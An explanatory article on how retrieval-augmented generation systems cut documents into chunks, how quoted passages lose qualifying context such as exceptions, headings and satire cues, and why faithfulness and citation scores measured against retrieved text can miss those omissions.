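# How AI retrieval systems misrepresent sources by quoting passages without their context

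## How does a retrieval system cut up documents and answer from the pieces?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and adds that text to a language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer from it, usually with links to the documents. On its own, a language model can draw only on what it learned in training, which goes out of date and does not include, say, a company's internal manuals. Help-desk chatbots, tools for searching a firm's contracts and AI search engines all use some version of RAG.

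The search step usually gives the model passages, often a few hundred words long, rather than whole documents, and the model receives nothing else from the source. A passage can match the original word for word and still mislead if it is separated from a sentence that qualifies it, such as one on the previous page. The model receives that sentence only if the software keeps it in the same passage or the search also retrieves the passage that contains it.

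### From a file to chunks

The system first extracts plain text from a PDF, web page or Word file. This step can lose some of the document. In a worked example, Microsoft runs the NASA e-book *Earth at Night* through a common PDF loader, and on one page the page number, book title and heading "Foreword" come out run together as "x Earth at NightForeword". Software that looks for headings probably can't recognize this one, though a person could. Microsoft also offers a layout model that labels headings and body text before the system cuts up the document.

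Then comes the cutting. The resulting pieces are chunks, and developers usually measure them in tokens, the units in which models count text (a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word). Four common ways of placing the cuts give quite different results on the same short paragraph, in this case an invented notice from a library:

> Members may borrow six books at a time. The loan period is three weeks. Reference books are an exception and must stay in the building. The café opens at nine and closes at five.

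| Method | Resulting chunks |
|---|---|
| Fixed-size, 12 words | (1) Members may borrow six books at a time. The loan period is (2) three weeks. Reference books are an exception and must stay in the (3) building. The café opens at nine and closes at five. |
| Sentence | Four chunks, one for each sentence |
| Recursive, at most 20 words | (1) Members may borrow six books at a time. The loan period is three weeks. (2) Reference books are an exception and must stay in the building. The café opens at nine and closes at five. |
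| Semantic | (1) Members may borrow six books at a time. The loan period is three weeks. Reference books are an exception and must stay in the building. (2) The café opens at nine and closes at five. |

Fixed-size cutting ends each chunk after a set number of words or tokens, regardless of where that falls in the text. Real chunks are much longer than twelve words, but the cuts are just as arbitrary. In an Oracle illustration with 40-word chunks, one chunk stops partway through a sentence about vector indexes and the next opens with "that allow you to query data".

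Sentence-based methods split text at punctuation marks. Systems often group several sentences into a chunk. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used groups of five in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, a comparison of methods for splitting documents.

Recursive cutting first splits text at paragraph breaks. If a piece is still over the size limit, it splits that piece into sentences, and then into words if necessary. Cloudflare uses this method in its AI Search product, and Chroma, a company that makes a database for RAG, recommends it as a starting point for most text. The library notice has 34 words and the limit is 20, so the splitter divides the notice into sentences and groups neighbouring ones into chunks that fit the limit. Every sentence stays whole, but the loan rule and its exception end up in different chunks, with the exception grouped with the sentence about the café.

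Semantic cutting compares each sentence with the next and cuts where the similarity is unusually low. The developer sets the threshold as a percentile, as in *SemanticChunkingConfiguration* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. On the notice, the cut would most likely fall before the café sentence, where a person would put it. This method takes more computing, and far more if a language model picks the cuts. Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, timed several methods on PoQuAD, a Polish question-answering dataset. Fixed-size cutting took under a second and a semantic method took 43 seconds. LumberChunker, which prompts a language model to find where the topic shifts, took almost ten hours.

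Many systems reduce the damage from cuts by overlapping chunks, which means repeating the end of one chunk at the start of the next. If the twelve-word chunks above overlapped by three words, the second would read "loan period is three weeks. Reference books are an exception and must", which puts "three weeks" back with "loan period". Overlap adds duplicate text to the store, and it helps only near a cut. Repeating a hundred tokens won't bring back a definition from ten pages earlier.

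### From a question to an answer

To make the chunks searchable, an embedding model turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that works like a set of coordinates. Texts about similar things get similar coordinates. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system compares it with the vector of every chunk. The usual measure, which Śmigielski and colleagues write out in full, is cosine similarity:

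similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

Here q is the question's vector and c is the chunk's. The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line divides out the lengths of the vectors, so only their direction counts. A score of 1 means the two point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The system keeps the k chunks with the highest scores, so developers call this step "top-k" retrieval.

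OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers, illustrates the advantage of vector similarity over keyword matching with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question, so it scores 0% on keywords, but it scores 65% on vector similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords but only 28% on vector similarity.

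Most systems embed each chunk in isolation, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so its vector doesn't reflect the text on either side. To include that context, some newer methods embed the whole document first or add a note on context to each chunk. Chroma illustrates the problem with isolated chunks using a paragraph from a software manual, split into sentences. One chunk explains what the connection timeout is. The next is only "The default value is 30 seconds", which doesn't mention a timeout. If a user asks how long the connection timeout is, the explanatory chunk may well rank first, and the chunk with the answer may not be retrieved. A later sentence, which warns that the read timeout is a different setting, is also a separate chunk.

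Commercial products add steps around the vector search. The file search in OpenAI's older Assistants product ran a keyword search alongside the vector search and then reranked the results. In reranking, a second model, usually slower and more accurate, scores each candidate against the question again and reorders the list. OpenAI's software can also rewrite the question before searching, and the rewrite can omit part of what was asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a question about safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials becomes "safety regulations for hazardous materials", which leaves out transport.

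All of these steps score how well a chunk fits the question, without checking whether the chunk is complete or whether another chunk substantially qualifies it. An exception that uses different words from the question can easily score below the cut-off.

The software then pastes the selected chunks into the prompt, together with the question and, typically, an instruction to answer from the text supplied. The number of chunks varies. Śmigielski and colleagues passed on the top five, within a limit of 4,000 tokens, while OpenAI returns up to ten results by default and lets developers raise that to fifty. Some systems search with small chunks but give the model larger passages. AWS's *How content chunking works for knowledge bases* describes a hierarchical option in which each small "child" chunk belongs to a bigger "parent", and the model gets the parent.

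The store also records which document each chunk came from, so the system can cite it. A reader who clicks on a citation may land on a forty-page report, even though the model received perhaps two paragraphs of it.

### Why systems cut at all

Today's models can take in very long inputs, but retrieval systems still cut documents into pieces of a few hundred words, partly because the separate model that makes the embeddings has a hard limit on input length. One of OpenAI's embedding models accepts 8,191 tokens, which Microsoft puts at around 6,000 words. If a document is longer than the limit, its vector does not represent the text past that point, and a search on that vector will not find it.

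Even a document short enough for the embedding model may make a poor vector. The list of numbers has the same length whether it represents one sentence or twenty pages, so a text that covers many subjects gets a blurred average of them. Details may disappear when 1,000 words are squeezed into an embedding meant for 200, according to Google Cloud's *Fine-tune RAG transformations*. OpenAI's older file search used vectors of just 256 numbers for chunks of up to 800 tokens. Microsoft gives the example of a wiki page on many sub-topics, which may fit the embedding model's limit but still be easier to find when split into pieces.

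Cost is another reason to send the model only pieces of a document, because it processes every token in its prompt for every question and somebody pays for that. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) loaded a 173-page PDF into OpenAI's file search and found that a single question sent 20 results to the model, 15,021 tokens in all. At August 2024 prices, that cost 7.5 cents with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and less than a quarter of a cent with the small version. Sending the whole PDF every time would presumably have cost several times as much. In a research report on cutting methods, Chroma adds that irrelevant text can distract the model. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has a stake in that argument, though the point about cost is hard to dispute.

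So developers want chunks small enough to find and large enough to understand, and the large providers have chosen quite different compromises. OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, the technical reference for its document search, gives a default of 800 tokens (about 600 words) with an overlap of 400, which means the store holds nearly all of a document twice. Google Cloud uses 1,024 tokens (about 770 words) with an overlap of 256. AWS's *Customize ingestion for a data source* gives a default of 300 tokens (about 225 words) with 20% overlap. The same sentence can therefore reach a model with more than three times as much text around it in one product as in another. AWS customers cannot change how their documents are cut up after they connect a data source.

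### Three settings

The pipeline described so far is for a private document store, where an organisation loads its own files and asks questions about them. Such a system loses layout when it extracts the text, then keeps only the top few chunks when it ranks them. Willison's 20 results held 57,017 characters. That is roughly 20 to 30 pages of print, or less without the text repeated where chunks overlap, so most of the PDF probably never reached the model.

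A web search assistant works on pages that somebody else has indexed. Search results typically include a snippet, a short extract from each page, and the assistant can either answer from the results or open the page. OpenAI's web search tool, for example, has separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding something within a page. An assistant that searches without opening a page may have only the snippet to answer from.

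A model may not receive all of a page even after opening it. In the basic version of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, every search result goes into the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. Newer versions let the model write a small program that filters the results first, "keeping only what's relevant and discarding the rest" (Anthropic, *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, 2026). Filtering raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test in which a system must find one well-hidden fact on the web. But a BrowseComp answer is correct if it names the fact, so discarding a caveat next to that fact would not lower the score.

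The assistant shortens the text again when it quotes its sources. Anthropic limits quotations in web citations to 150 characters. In the sample response in its documentation, the answer gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date and birthplace, but the attached quotation ends partway through a list of his professions. The quotation includes the date but not the birthplace, so readers have to open the page to check where he was born.

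Deep research systems run many searches and write long reports from the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes one in which a lead agent (a language model that uses tools in a loop) plans the work and starts several subagents. These research different parts of the question in parallel and send back their findings. Anthropic contrasts this with ordinary RAG, which fetches the chunks most similar to the question and answers from those. A subagent can search again when its first results seem inadequate, so it may find an exception that a single search would have missed.

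A multi-agent system can also lose context because its subagents send the lead agent only summaries. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's engineering advice, a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If it started with 40,000, the lead agent gets between a fortieth and a twentieth of that, in the subagent's wording rather than the source's. The lead agent writes the report from these summaries. A separate citation agent then goes through the documents and the finished report, looking for places in the sources to attach to the claims.

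## What meaning can a passage lose when it is cut from its document?

Authors usually write for people who have read the earlier pages. A sentence on page nine may depend on a name from page eight and a definition from page two, and the author has no reason to repeat either. The table lists seven things a passage commonly loses when a system cuts it out. The sentence about the emperor comes from *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025), a paper on document search, and the other examples are fictional.

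| What goes missing | The passage on its own | The rest of the document |
|---|---|---|
| The person behind a pronoun | "He became emperor in 1804." | The paragraphs before it are about Napoleon. |
| The definition of a term | "We refund the full price for a serious fault." | A "serious fault" is one that makes the machine dangerous. |
| The "do not" above a list | "Use bleach. Scrub with wire wool." | The line above the list is "When cleaning the lens, do not:" |
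| The exception to a rule | "Staff may carry five days of leave into the new year." | Two pages later comes "Staff on probation may not carry leave over." |
| The population or date of a finding | "One commuter in three cycles to work." | The survey covered one university town in 1974. |
| The author's rejection of a view | "Going out with wet hair gives you a cold." | The next sentence is "My grandmother believed this, and she was wrong." |
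| The signs of satire | "From May, the council will tax birdsong." | The page belongs to a humour site, next to a story about striking garden gnomes. |

### Gaps that show and gaps that don't

A missing name is the easiest loss to notice. Readers can see that "he" is unidentified in "He became emperor in 1804", and a reasonably good model can detect it too. But the problem often occurs earlier, during retrieval, when a search for Napoleon misses the passage, as in Chroma's example of the connection timeout.

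*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a real case in which a system found a sentence attributing the Philippines' risk of natural disasters to the country's location, but missed a second relevant sentence. That sentence begins "In addition, the country faces the Pacific Ocean" and puts the ocean's share of the world's typhoons at 60%. The system may have missed it because it says "the country" instead of naming the Philippines.

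Missing definitions are harder to notice because defined terms tend to be ordinary words. Most people think they know what a "serious fault" is, so a customer with a broken display may expect a refund even if the contract's definition excludes it. Contracts often capitalise defined terms, which is at least a hint that a definition exists.

A quoted rule can look complete even when its exception has been left out. Credit card agreements contain many rules with exceptions, and Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, built a test for language models from 27 of these agreements. In one agreement, the minimum payment is 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, plus any amount past due or over the credit limit. Under an exception in the next sentence, customers who owe less than $15 pay only what they owe.

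If a customer owes $10 with nothing past due, two per cent of the balance is 20 cents. A model given only the first sentence would therefore pick the larger figure and state the minimum payment as $15, which is more than the customer owes. A cut between the two sentences is enough to cause this error, and the median agreement, at 9,115 words, would be split into about forty chunks at AWS's default size, even without overlap.

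In a separate retrieval test, Hiray and colleagues found chunks that left out conditions and exceptions. But retrieval isn't the only cause of such errors. Of the 50 wrong answers they reviewed from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, 27 missed a condition. Those answers seem to come from the main test, which had no retrieval step, so a model can evidently miss a condition in text it has been given. The errors often involved late payments or small balances, where they are more likely to hurt people with little money.

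Authors tend to give the date and population of a study once, in the title or an early section, and then report the findings. A passage cut from a 1974 survey might read "One commuter in three cycles to work", with nothing to show that the figure is half a century old. Developers can store each document's date with its chunks, which helps keep obsolete information out of answers, according to *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026). But a document's date isn't always the date of its findings, since a history of cycling published last year could quote the 1974 survey.

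An author who argues against a view has to state it first, and that statement may match a question better than the rebuttal does. Quartz's *Google will always answer your questions but you shouldn't always let it* illustrates the problem with Google's quoted answers using the example of Tom Scocca, a journalist who wrote a 2012 article challenging the accepted wisdom on how long onions take to caramelise. In an article like that, the disputed cooking time and the correct one are both about onions and minutes, so vector similarity doesn't show which one the author accepts.

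The text of a satirical article may contain no sign that it is satire. Readers recognise a humour site by its name, its layout and the absurd headlines around the story. Text extraction can discard all of these before the software divides the text into chunks, so choosing better chunk boundaries would not restore them. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, written for older Americans, warns that Google's AI can mistake satire for fact.

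### Two sentences from a trial report

Several losses can affect the same passage. Here is a fictional report on a new drug, shortened to its essentials:

A passage cut from its document can lose the limits on its claims and the results that came later. Suppose a trial report has a section headed "First month" that reads, "Relapses fell from 20% to 10%. No serious side effects were seen." An earlier section states that only people under 65 took part. A later one reports that three patients had liver failure in the second month and that the investigators stopped the trial. If a retrieval system quotes the first-month passage without its heading or the other sections, readers can't tell that the findings cover only one month and only people under 65, and they may conclude that the treatment is safe.

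A 70-year-old asks whether the drug has serious side effects. The system retrieves the two sentences under "First month" without the heading, and the model generates an answer stating that relapses halved and that the trial found no serious side effects. Both statements match the retrieved text, so the answer would score perfectly if checked against that text alone. The 70-year-old may well conclude that the drug is safe. But the trial included nobody of that age, the finding of no serious side effects covered only the first month, and the investigators then stopped the trial because of liver failure.

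Restoring the heading would help a little. It would show that the result covered only one month, and the model might then search for what happened next. The age limit would still be missing. A larger chunk that ran on into the second month would include the liver failure but not the age limit, because that comes before the passage.

The search may even rank the misleading sentence higher, because "No serious side effects were seen" repeats the words of the question, while the sentence about liver failure doesn't contain "side effects".

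*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* points out that headings carry a lot of meaning in legal and scientific documents. It tests search systems on this with 120 questions written about a single insurance document, all ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know how the document is organised.

### The seizure snippet

Google sometimes answers a question with a short excerpt from a website, shown in a box at the top of its search results and called a featured snippet. In one documented case, which didn't involve a chatbot, a featured snippet quoted a list without its "do not."

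In October 2021, someone posted a screenshot on Twitter of misleading Google results for the search "had a seizure now what", according to *Search quality complaints and imaginary repair* (Griffin and Lurie, 2022), a study of how Google handles complaints. Google had listed a series of "do not" items as things to do, Robertson reported in a 2022 article for The Verge, *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*. Google presumably copied the items themselves correctly.

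Reversing first-aid advice for seizures is dangerous. Some people believe, for instance, that they should put something between the teeth of a person having a seizure. The Red Cross warns in *Seizures* that this is unsafe because it can knock a tooth loose and put the person at risk of choking.

Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president for search, acknowledged the error in a call with reporters. He said the remedy was to make sure that the algorithms "appropriately extract enough of the context". Google was announcing two other improvements to snippets at the time, and Nayak conceded that neither would have caught this error. The first checks a snippet against other highly ranked pages, which is a sensible way to catch a wrong number. But good pages about seizures may well list the same items, also under "do not", so comparing only the items would show no disagreement.

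The second improvement deals with questions that have a false premise. Google once answered the question "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?" with the date of Lincoln's death. The date was right, but as an answer to that question it took on a meaning it never had on the original page. So a passage can also mislead because of the text that a system puts next to it.

In January 2026 a Google executive confirmed that the company still sometimes shows a featured snippet when it can't generate an AI Overview, the AI-written answer at the top of its results. The snippet can look like an AI Overview, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Falls Back To Featured Snippets When AI Overviews Don't Generate* (2026).

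### How often does copied text mislead?

The founding measurement of this problem comes from research on extractive summarisers, which copy sentences, or parts of sentences, from a document and add no words. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) tested whether their summaries are faithful to the source. The study took 100 news articles from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories and gathered summaries of each from 16 extractive systems, 1,600 in all. Four people with training in the field, including two of the authors, spent about three months labelling the summaries, with two people checking each one against its article.

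At least one fault appeared in 484 summaries, or 30.3%. Four of the five types of fault appear in summaries of a single article about Mount Everest. The article begins with the fact that most climbers who attempt the mountain never reach the top. It continues, "But they do leave their trash", which amounts to thousands of pounds, and "That's why" a team from the Indian army plans to climb up and collect some. It later mentions that more than 200 climbers have died trying to reach the peak.

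| Type of fault | Example | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference | A summary omits the trash sentences, so "That's why" seems to mean that the army is going because most climbers fail. | 3.9% |
| Incomplete reference | A summary opens with "That's why" and never gives the reason. | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse link | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs straight into "to clean up the trash", as if the cleaning had killed them. | 1.1% |
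| Incomplete discourse link | A summary opens with "But they do leave their trash", and the "but" has nothing to contrast with. | 10.7% |
| Otherwise misleading | A summary of another article, about a steak-eating contest, suggests that the wrong contestants won. | 4.9% |

Some summaries had more than one fault, so the shares add up to more than 30.3%. In the steak contest, a 124-pound mother of four beat all the pairs of football players and professional wrestlers by eating more than 13 pounds of steak. Readers of the summary could easily think the football players and wrestlers had won.

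Most of the faults were visible gaps, such as a "but" or a "that" with nothing before it. At most one summary in ten contained an incorrect reference or link or was otherwise misleading. Zhang and colleagues regard the otherwise misleading summaries as less severe than those with incorrect references or links, since each copied statement still follows from the article. That ranking is debatable, because a reader who thinks the wrestlers won has no reason to check the article, unlike a reader puzzled by a stray "but".

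In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an article about newborn quintuplets, the Busby girls, mentions early news reports that they were the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States. The article then corrects those reports, noting that another set was born in Texas in 1959. The summary ends with "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". Zhang and colleagues point out that this omits the country. It also omits the attribution to early reports and the correction, so the summary makes a claim that the article had explicitly rejected.

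The position of the copied text made a large difference. A system that copies each article's first three sentences had the fewest problems, with an average of 0.05 types of fault per summary. The worst system, averaging 1.04, picked fragments from anywhere in the article to match a human-written summary as closely as possible. Sentences from the middle of a news story often depend on earlier text, unlike the opening. Retrieval systems also take text from wherever the match is best.

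Even so, 30.3% is not an estimate for RAG, because a chunk usually keeps several neighbouring sentences together, which should prevent many of the broken references, and the language model then writes its own answer. News stories are also a narrow sample, though Zhang and colleagues checked 23 summaries of medical papers too and found nine cases of the same four kinds of broken reference and link. Copying seems safer than rewriting. In two earlier studies of the same news collection, about 30% and 42% of rewritten summaries were unfaithful, although those studies used different definitions.

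Automatic checks mostly missed the faults. Zhang and colleagues measured how well five existing metrics correlated with the human labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Four scored between −0.04 and 0.17. The fifth, BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the wording of two texts, scored 0.37. FactCC, one of the four weaker metrics, was trained on examples in which every sentence copied from a source counted as faithful, so it was unlikely to flag copied sentences.

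The paper's metric, ExtEval, had a higher correlation, 0.54. It checks for pronouns without referents, for words such as "but" that are missing the sentence before or after them, and for differences in emotional tone between the summary and the article. But its correlation was only 0.04 on the otherwise misleading summaries. Software can detect a loss of meaning when the wording shows signs of it, and the wording of the steak summary showed none.

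Language models that answer in quotations can also take them out of context. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 build answers from word-for-word quotations, 14.5 words long on average. This spares readers from checking a paraphrase, but they still need to check that the quotation is not out of context. Quoting out of context was the only reason that citations in these answers failed to support the text. In one case, the model quoted an option from a multiple-choice question as if it were a fact.

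### Which omissions matter?

Every quotation leaves out almost all of its document, and most of these omissions are harmless. An omission matters when someone who reads only the passage would believe something that the whole document does not support.

An answer about loans can leave out the café's opening hours from the library notice in the previous section without misleading anyone about loans, but if it leaves out the rule that reference books must stay in the building, somebody may try to borrow an encyclopedia. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), a paper on judging summaries, similarly counts missing context as a problem if it changes how people would interpret the information, but does not count a simplification that keeps the core meaning.

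Whether an omission is harmful depends on the question. The two sentences from the drug trial answer "What happened to relapses in the first month?" well, because the question supplies the missing heading, but they are a poor answer to "Is this drug safe?" A developer therefore can't decide, when the system stores a chunk, whether it will be safe to quote.

Whether a passage misleads also depends on the reader. A doctor who sees "No serious side effects were seen" will probably want to know for how long and in which patients, but a worried patient may not. In the labelling by Zhang and colleagues, at least one annotator considered 149 summaries misleading in the fifth sense, but both did for only 79, even after each had reviewed the cases that only the other had marked. The 4.9% in the table counts only those 79, and counting all 149 would raise it to 9.3%.

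A passage that is visibly missing information is a borderline case. A reader who sees only "He became emperor in 1804" may be puzzled about who "he" was but isn't misled. However, a model instructed to answer may guess, and if it guesses wrong, the reader gets a false statement with a real citation. One possible fix is to rewrite such sentences so that they make sense alone.

A quoted passage is always compared with its document, which may itself be wrong. If the trial's investigators had hidden the liver failures, the two sentences could agree with the whole report and still endanger patients. The investigators would be at fault, and no change to the retrieval system could fix the problem.

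Some documents also lose much less meaning than others when they are cut. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, a study of training data for language models, that the passages in some long documents depend heavily on one another, while other long documents consist largely of independent passages. A recipe collection probably loses little if each recipe stays whole. In a contract, a definition on page two can change the meaning of a clause on page thirty.

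## Why can an answer match its retrieved passage and still misstate the source?

Developers usually test a RAG system by comparing its answers with the passages it retrieved. If a passage omits an exception stated elsewhere in the document, the test doesn't check for it, so an answer can get full marks and still misstate the document. The score is usually called "faithfulness", which is easy to mistake for faithfulness to the source, but it only measures faithfulness to the passage.

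### How the scores work

The score is a simple fraction:

faithfulness = claims that the retrieved text supports / all claims in the answer

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced software that measures, without human labels, what share of an answer's claims the retrieved text supports. A language model first splits the answer into short statements. A second prompt gives it those statements and the retrieved text, and it writes a brief explanation and a yes or no for each statement. The score is the number of yeses divided by the number of statements, so an answer with four supported statements out of five scores 0.8.

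Other tools use different scoring rules. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering in companies, gives half a point for partial support and counts common knowledge as supported. Its instructions to the judge model specify that the score measures grounding in the retrieved text, "not factual correctness against the reference".

Es and colleagues tested their method, Ragas, on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question from each page's introduction, then answered it both with and without the introduction. Two people picked the more faithful answer in each pair. Ragas scores matched their choices 95% of the time, compared with 72% for scores out of ten from ChatGPT. But this was a fairly easy contrast, because the events were too recent to be in ChatGPT's training data. The introduction is also probably the most self-contained part of a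 Wikipedia page, so the result may not hold for text cut from the middle of a contract.

Splitting an answer into statements can itself strip context. For example, a careless split of "In the first month, relapses halved and nobody had serious side effects" might produce "Nobody had serious side effects." This drops the time limit, so the judge checks a broader claim than the answer made. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an extracted claim must make sense alone and keep the meaning it had in the answer.

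Ragas also has a context relevance score, which divides the number of retrieved sentences that are crucial to the question by the total number retrieved. If only one sentence is crucial, a two-sentence passage scores 1/2 and a ten-sentence passage scores 1/10. The score was meant to save money and avoid distracting the model, but it gives developers who tune a system on it a reason to trim the text around a matching sentence, which may include its heading or an exception to it.

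Citations have their own scores, which take the same form:

| Measure | Count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | Statements that their citations fully support | All statements that need a citation |
| Citation precision | Citations that support their statement | All citations |

If an answer has three statements that need citations and its citations fully support two of them, its citation recall is 2/3. If it has four citations and three support their statements, its citation precision is 3/4. A system that cited every web page for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

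These definitions come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), in which people judged each statement against the cited web pages. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated this check with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They also replaced web pages with 100-word passages, which are easier for people to check and to fit into a model's input.

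An answer can match its retrieved passage and still misstate the source if the source gives an exception outside that passage. Gao and colleagues tried a shortcut that used the top retrieved passage as the answer and cited that same passage, and it got almost perfect citation scores. Their separate fluency and correctness checks exposed the shortcut, because the copied text was unnaturally long and a shortened version missed too many of the expected answers. Neither check tests whether the answer omits an exception found elsewhere in the source.

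Citation scores also depend heavily on the scoring rules. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 answers in two ways. Citation precision was 39.5% under the rules of Gao and colleagues and 72.3% under a revised version. Part of the gap may arise because the original rules give a citation no credit unless the statement's citations together support all of it.

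### Scoring the trial report

In the previous section's fictional drug trial, the system retrieved "Relapses fell from 20% to 10%. No serious side effects were seen", without the heading "First month" or the later cases of liver failure. If the model answers, "Relapses fell from 20% to 10%; the drug had no serious side effects", its answer is faithful to the retrieved passage but not to the source.

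| Claim | Against the passage | Against the whole report |
|---|---|---|
| Relapses fell from 20% to 10%. | Supported | Supported |
| The drug had no serious side effects. | Supported | Contradicted |
| **Score** | **2/2** | **1/2** |

Even 1/2 is generous. The relapse figures cover one month and only people under 65, and a strict judge might want the answer to mention that.

Checking every answer against the whole document would catch this error. An answer needs the document's support, but it can have that support and still mislead by leaving something out. For example, the whole report supports the answer "No serious side effects were seen in the first month," so that answer scores 1/1. A patient who reads it may still conclude that the drug is safe, because it omits the liver failures in the second month. The formula counts only the claims in the answer, so the omission doesn't lower the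 score.

The worse answer may get the higher passage-level score here. Neither retrieved sentence mentions a month, so a strict judge could mark "in the first month" as unsupported while accepting "the drug had no serious side effects".

Catching the omission requires checking whether the document contains anything that would change the reader's conclusion. This may be difficult for models. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, gave models each claim and some context, but not the full evidence. The models could often infer how readers would interpret a message, but were considerably less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when the cause was omitted information or displaced context.

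### The highest score went to a system with no sources

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of searching 40,181 passages derived from PubMed, a database of medical research. They used 250 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering test. Each method gave GPT-4o-mini ten chunks of up to 512 tokens, and everything else stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also judged them, using the testing tool DeepEval. In a sixth condition, the model got no retrieved text.

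The five retrieval systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness. The system with nothing to be faithful to scored 0.978.

Bal and Puhan call this an artefact of the tool. By their account, DeepEval counts a claim as faithful if it doesn't contradict the retrieved text, and no claim can contradict empty text. Ragas requires the text to support the claim, so by its definition the same answers should score close to zero. The paper's methods section also defines faithfulness as support, but the contradiction rule appears only with the results. "Faithfulness" scores from two products could easily measure different things.

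A contradiction rule is particularly bad at detecting context stripping. A shorter passage contains fewer statements that the answer could contradict, so removing a caveat can only help the score. In the trial example, the system that leaves out the liver failures passes, while a system that retrieves them may fail.

Faithfulness scores also did little to separate the five real systems. They varied by less than 0.01, while contextual precision, which measures how much of the retrieved text was relevant, ranged from 0.671 to 0.852. LASAGNA, a study of chunking, also found that retrieval and faithfulness scores were uncorrelated. The system without sources did stand out on answer relevancy, scoring 0.287 while the others scored at least 0.658. Bal and Puhan conclude that nobody should report faithfulness on its own, which seems right.

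Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts*, had the more basic problem of getting a score at all. They split 13 theses, with a median length of about 16,000 words, into chunks in three ways and asked ten questions about each thesis under each method. Five questions were about general details such as the author and supervisors, and five were specific to the thesis. They scored the resulting 390 measurements with Ragas.

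The faithfulness calculation failed in 44% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the other metrics, because the judge model timed out or returned invalid values. Discarding these cases could skew the sample toward easier answers, since the judge may fail more often on difficult ones. On the general questions, the judge also rated some answers as faithful and relevant when the retrieved text was largely irrelevant. Kreileder and colleagues suspect that the model was answering from its general knowledge of what theses look like.

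The judge was a small model with 8 billion parameters, chosen to fit on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. A frontier model would presumably fail far less often, so the 44% failure rate shouldn't count against Ragas in general. But it is a concern for organisations that run everything on their own modest hardware, perhaps because their documents are confidential.

### What does "according to the source" mean?

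*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which both Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues build on. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s".

The standard requires raters to interpret an answer in the context of the question. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old", raters must judge the full claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. They first decide whether they understand the reply without seeing the source. Then they see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the reply.

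The source's context is treated more loosely, because P can be a document, a paragraph or a single sentence. In the paper's tests, P was the whole article for news summaries, a retrieved passage for one set of conversations and one retrieved Wikipedia sentence for another.

Under the instructions to raters, an answer fails if it misrepresents the source because it is "missing important context". Raters should also consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a test that comes from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public broadcaster. Judged against the whole trial report, "no serious side effects were seen in the first month" should fail as an answer about safety, since the investigators stopped the trial over liver failure and would hardly agree with it. But a rater who sees only the two retrieved sentences can't know about the liver failure.

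Raters can flag a source that is too short or ambiguous to judge, and the scores leave out flagged items. In one example, the source gives the venue for "the event" without naming the event, so raters can't tell whether it is the golf tournament in the question. Excluding these items makes sense for scoring the model that wrote the answer, but it also removes the most obvious cases of context stripping from the results, while passages that lack context but look complete are still scored and pass.

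Missing context can also make a good answer look unsupported. One system stated that Ann Veneman, a former US agriculture secretary, received an award from the University of California, Davis in 2009. The retrieved passage described the award but called the recipient only "she" and "veneman", and three of the five raters marked the answer as not attributable. A fuller version of the document would probably have made clear who the recipient was.

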